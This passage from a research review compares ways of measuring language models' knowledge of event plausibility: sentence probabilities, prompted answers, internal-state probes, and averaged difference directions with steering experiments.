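However, the 84% comes from the best of four prompts, which a researcher could identify only by checking the answers against the labels. The same prompt was useless with Falcon and MPT. Asking whether a sentence "makes sense" or "is likely", instead of whether it is plausible, did not change the general pattern.

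### What instruction tuning does to the probabilities

Instruction tuning might help, because training a model towards the responses people want could correct for some of the reporting bias in text. The next table shows pair accuracy, measured by sentence probability, before and after tuning.

| | Mistral | Falcon | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible swaps | 95% → 93% | 97% → 94% | 93% → 93% |
| Unlikely swaps | 82% → 73% | 79% → 74% | 71% → 71% |
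| One word replaced | 91% → 93% | 92% → 91% | 93% → 93% |

Only three of the nine differences were statistically significant. Mistral got worse on the unlikely swaps and slightly better on the replaced words, and Falcon got worse on the impossible swaps. Tuning usually had little effect on sentence probabilities, but it can make results substantially worse.

One possible reason is that a tuned model has been trained to write replies, and an isolated sentence about a nanny doesn't resemble one. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss came from active sentences, and passive sentences resemble replies no more than active ones do. Scoring the same sentences inside a conversation would show how much the format matters. Results for a tuned model are a poor guide to its base version, so a study that can test both should report both.

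### Newer models answer better

The prompting results from 2023 and 2024 come from models that were poor at following instructions by today's standards. Newer comparisons don't support a general rule that probabilities work better than prompted answers.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probabilities were more accurate than prompted answers in models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in models with 70 billion or more.

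In October 2026, Pasternak found the same kind of reversal in smaller models, using a test of meaning in which the paired sentences differ in which word is stressed. Probabilities worked best in the small models, but Gemma 4 31B chose the right sentence 95.3% of the time when asked to pick between the two, the highest score in the study by any method. Yes-or-no questions about one sentence at a time did much worse, even though Pasternak scored them by comparing the answers for the two sentences, which is fairer than requiring both answers to be right.

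Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom write such emphasis unprompted, which disturbs the probabilities but matters less in a prompt, where the model reads the stressed words. When random symbols replaced the usual marks, accuracy fell less for prompts that asked the model to pick between two sentences than it did for probabilities. These prompts significantly beat probability in twelve of 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from five.

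The same reasoning might apply to "The laptop bought the teacher", which a model would also rarely write. Pasternak proposes grammatical nonsense as a next test. None of these newer comparisons uses the swapped-role or award-and-battle pairs, so the results of Kauf and colleagues for those pairs are out of date but have no direct replacement.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports higher accuracy for prompts than for probabilities in nearly all its models. It tests scalar inference, as when "some" suggests "not all". But it defines accuracy as the share of all items answered "true", so a model that tends to answer "true" to any statement would score well. Its results are therefore weaker evidence for prompting than those from Pasternak's pairs, where one sentence must score higher than the other.

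### Answers that depend on position

A model asked to choose between sentences labelled A and B may pick A because it comes first rather than because of its content. Researchers therefore present each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a model favours the letter "A" by 3 units of log probability and the sensible sentence by 0.5. The sensible sentence then leads by 3.5 when it is labelled A and trails by 2.5 when it is labelled B. The average is +0.5, so the pair counts as correct, although the model answered "A" both times.

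*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* checks for this by measuring the share of pairs where the model chooses the same sentence in both orders. For ten of 19 models, the share was below 5%. Size didn't explain the low consistency, since a 12-billion-parameter model was among the ten, while an instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model was consistent on about two-thirds of pairs. Another model had the third-highest prompted accuracy in the study but was consistent on fewer than one pair in five.

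The study concludes that a prompted score from such a model measures its preference for a position, not its knowledge of grammar. That is true of the answers a user would see, but it overstates the case for the averaged score. A model that responded only to position would average about 50% across the two orders. A high average suggests that the content of the sentences affected the model's answer probabilities, though too weakly to change the answer. Reporting both the averaged score and the accuracy of the actual answers separates content's effect on the probabilities from its effect on the answers.

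### Whether an answer reports the model's own probabilities

If prompts and probabilities measured the same knowledge, a model that did well on both should make similar mistakes on both. Song and colleagues found little sign of this. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two methods after correcting for chance, was only about 0.25. If both methods were right on 90% of pairs, for example, they would agree on 82% of pairs with unrelated mistakes and on 86.5% with a kappa of 0.25.

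Song and colleagues then tested whether prompting a model reveals its own probabilities. Some of their models differed only in the random starting point of their training. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its prompted answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of such a near-identical model. The study detected no such difference. It can't rule out a small effect, but it gives no support to the idea that prompting a model reveals its sentence probabilities.

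One response is that only the probabilities show what a model knows of a language, while its answers show facts it has learned about the language. Pasternak suggests instead that a language model has to interpret text as well as produce it, and may use different knowledge for each. Prompts would then test something like comprehension and probabilities something like production, so a full assessment would need both. This reading fits the agreement figures at least as well, and it doesn't require deciding which kind of knowledge is the real one.

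### Models that don't expose their probabilities

Researchers often have no choice of method. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain arbitrary token probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Song and colleagues tested only open models because most commercial ones don't provide the necessary values.

This is why Oba and Sugawara had to prompt GPT-5 in CxMP, their test of constructions. They showed it both versions of the text, labelled A and B in random order, and told it to choose the more likely one. They treat its score as an approximate upper limit for the open models.

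Although the prompt is worded like a probability comparison, GPT-5's answer isn't one. GPT-5 saw both versions side by side, whereas the open models processed each version separately. Its choice also doesn't show how large the difference was. And given what Song and colleagues found, there's no reason to assume that a model asked about likelihood bases its answer on its own probabilities.

GPT-5 may have had a further advantage. Oba and Sugawara used a GPT-5 model to write the sentences, then had a language model judge whether each sentence matched its follow-up, and kept only the pairs that passed. If GPT-5 did the judging, this would have removed items on which it disagreed with the intended answer. People agreed with nearly all the labels in the sample that Oba and Sugawara checked, so the items are mostly sound, but the filter could still have raised GPT-5's score relative to the other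 models' scores.

The gap between GPT-5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama therefore reflects differences in both model and method. Giving Llama the same prompt would help separate the two effects. If Llama scored much higher when prompted than it did from its probabilities, part of the gap would be due to the method.

### Reading plausibility from internal states

Researchers can examine open models more directly by looking at their internal representations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a sentence describes a plausible event.

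The 2023 study that reported the swapped-role results also tested probes on the same sentences. For pairs like the laptop example, the probes were nearly perfect in the later layers. For pairs like the nanny example, they rose above chance only in later layers and mostly stayed short of perfect, so the gap found in the probabilities also appeared in the models' internal representations.

A probe trained on the laptop sentences did worse on the nanny sentences, but one trained on the nanny sentences did about equally well on both. The first probe could succeed by detecting an inanimate noun in the wrong role. That cue is missing from the nanny sentences, where both nouns refer to people, so the second probe had to rely on something more general.

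Changing the sentence structure reduced the probes' performance more. Probes trained on active sentences did much worse on passive ones, and in early layers they scored below chance. They may have learned the order of the nouns, since "teacher" comes before "laptop" in the sensible active sentence but after it in the sensible passive one. Probes trained on both structures did as well as those trained and tested on one. The internal states therefore contain information about plausibility that doesn't depend on structure, but a probe may not learn to use it unless the training examples rule out an easier cue.

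### From paired differences to a direction

Lepori and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no trained classifier. They took sentences from *Shades of Zero*, in which Hu and colleagues had given each event probable, improbable, impossible and senseless endings. For any two of these categories, the method works as follows:

1. Run both sentences of a pair through the model and record its internal state at the final full stop, in one layer.
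2. Subtract the state for one sentence from the state for the other.
3. Average these differences over all the pairs. The result is a direction in the space of internal states.
4. For a new pair, multiply each sentence's state by the direction, number by number, and add up the products. This is the sentence's projection, and the sentence with the larger projection counts as the more possible one.

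They chose the layer by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the pairs and checking which layer classified them best.

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The values here are invented.

| Event | Improbable ending | Senseless ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking a cake inside an airfryer / a sigh | (3, 5) | (1, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Chilling a drink using snow / yesterday | (6, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, −1) |
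| Washing your hair with detergent / applause | (2, 7) | (1, 4) | (1, 3) |
| **Average** | | | **(2, 1)** |

The two sentences in each row share a topic, so subtracting one state from the other removes much of the information about cakes or drinks. Averaging the differences then reduces the effect of anything specific to one pair.

In a new pair of sentences, either "the traveler" or "the microscope" funds scientific research. If the states are (4, 2) and (2, 4), the projections are 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 and 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8. The method correctly picks the traveler, although "microscope" is more closely related to research.

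Lepori and colleagues tested the directions on three other collections without recalculating them. The test was demanding because the senseless endings in the original sentences were mostly abstract nouns like "sigh", while two of the new collections contained animacy violations. The third included biological impossibilities, such as somebody being born with two wings.

In the models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probabilities for every pair of categories, sometimes by a wide margin. The directions did well even on the pairs where word association skewed the probabilities. Both methods did well on the laptop pairs.

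The comparison favours the directions in one respect, because they use labelled examples to calculate the average and choose the layer, whereas sentence probability uses none. Lepori and colleagues partly controlled for this by using the same labels to choose among random directions, which did worse. They also tried the directions along which the model's states vary most in ordinary text. Those worked on the microscope kind of pair but not on the laptop kind, so only the averaged differences worked on both.

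Results for the smaller models were mixed, and probabilities were better at separating probable events from senseless ones. Size may not be the only reason, since most of the small models were also older. Four of the six models below 2 billion parameters were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

### Judging one sentence at a time

A projection also gives a usable score for a single sentence, which raw probability does not. To show this, Lepori and colleagues predicted what share of people would call an event possible, using either projections onto three directions or the sentence's log probability. They fitted each prediction to people's answers for the other sentences in the collection. These are some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B:

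| Somebody is about to | People | From projections | From probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The probabilities hardly separate five hours from five years, while the projections put all three durations in the right order. These are selected examples, but the projections also fitted people's answers better than the probabilities did across the full collections. The projections have more flexibility because they use three numbers instead of one, but sets of three random directions didn't fit as well.

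It's less clear what the directions represent. Projections onto the direction separating probable from improbable events tracked people's ratings of how likely the events were. Projections onto the direction separating impossible from senseless events tracked how easy a sentence is to picture. But projections onto the direction separating improbable from impossible events were related to several ratings, including how grammatical a sentence sounded, so this direction may mix possibility with other properties.

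### Whether the model uses the distinction

These results suggest that a model can encode a distinction that its sentence probabilities do not reflect, so low pair accuracy is poor evidence that the model lacks the distinction.

Researchers who read information out of a model's states can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that the model uses it. The information may be a by-product of other computations and have no effect on what the model does.

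Lepori and colleagues offer preliminary evidence against this. They added a direction, multiplied by five, to the internal states of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B while the models continued 30 sentence openings. After "Someone measured the furniture using a", Gemma normally produced continuations like a tape measure or a ruler. With the direction for impossible events added, it produced a telescope or a microscope, and with the direction for senseless events, "word" and "team". The steering didn't always work, and Llama still wrote that somebody hit the ball with a bat when steered towards nonsense.

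To test the steering, they measured how surprising the unsteered model found the new continuations. Surprisal rose from improbable to impossible to senseless, as they had hoped. But any large disturbance of a model's states might make its text more surprising, and a longer direction disturbs them more. They compared the steered text only with unsteered text, not with text steered by random directions of the same lengths, so the rise could partly reflect the size of the disturbance. The telescope is better evidence, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce a measuring tool of the wrong kind.

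Successful steering shows only that a model responds to the direction when a researcher amplifies it. To test whether the model relies on the direction when scoring ordinary sentences, a researcher could remove it from the internal states and recompute the sentence probabilities. If accuracy on easy pairs such as "doctor" against "stamp" fell more than after removing a random direction, the original direction would be contributing to the probabilities. If accuracy stayed the same, the model would probably be ranking those sentences by other means.
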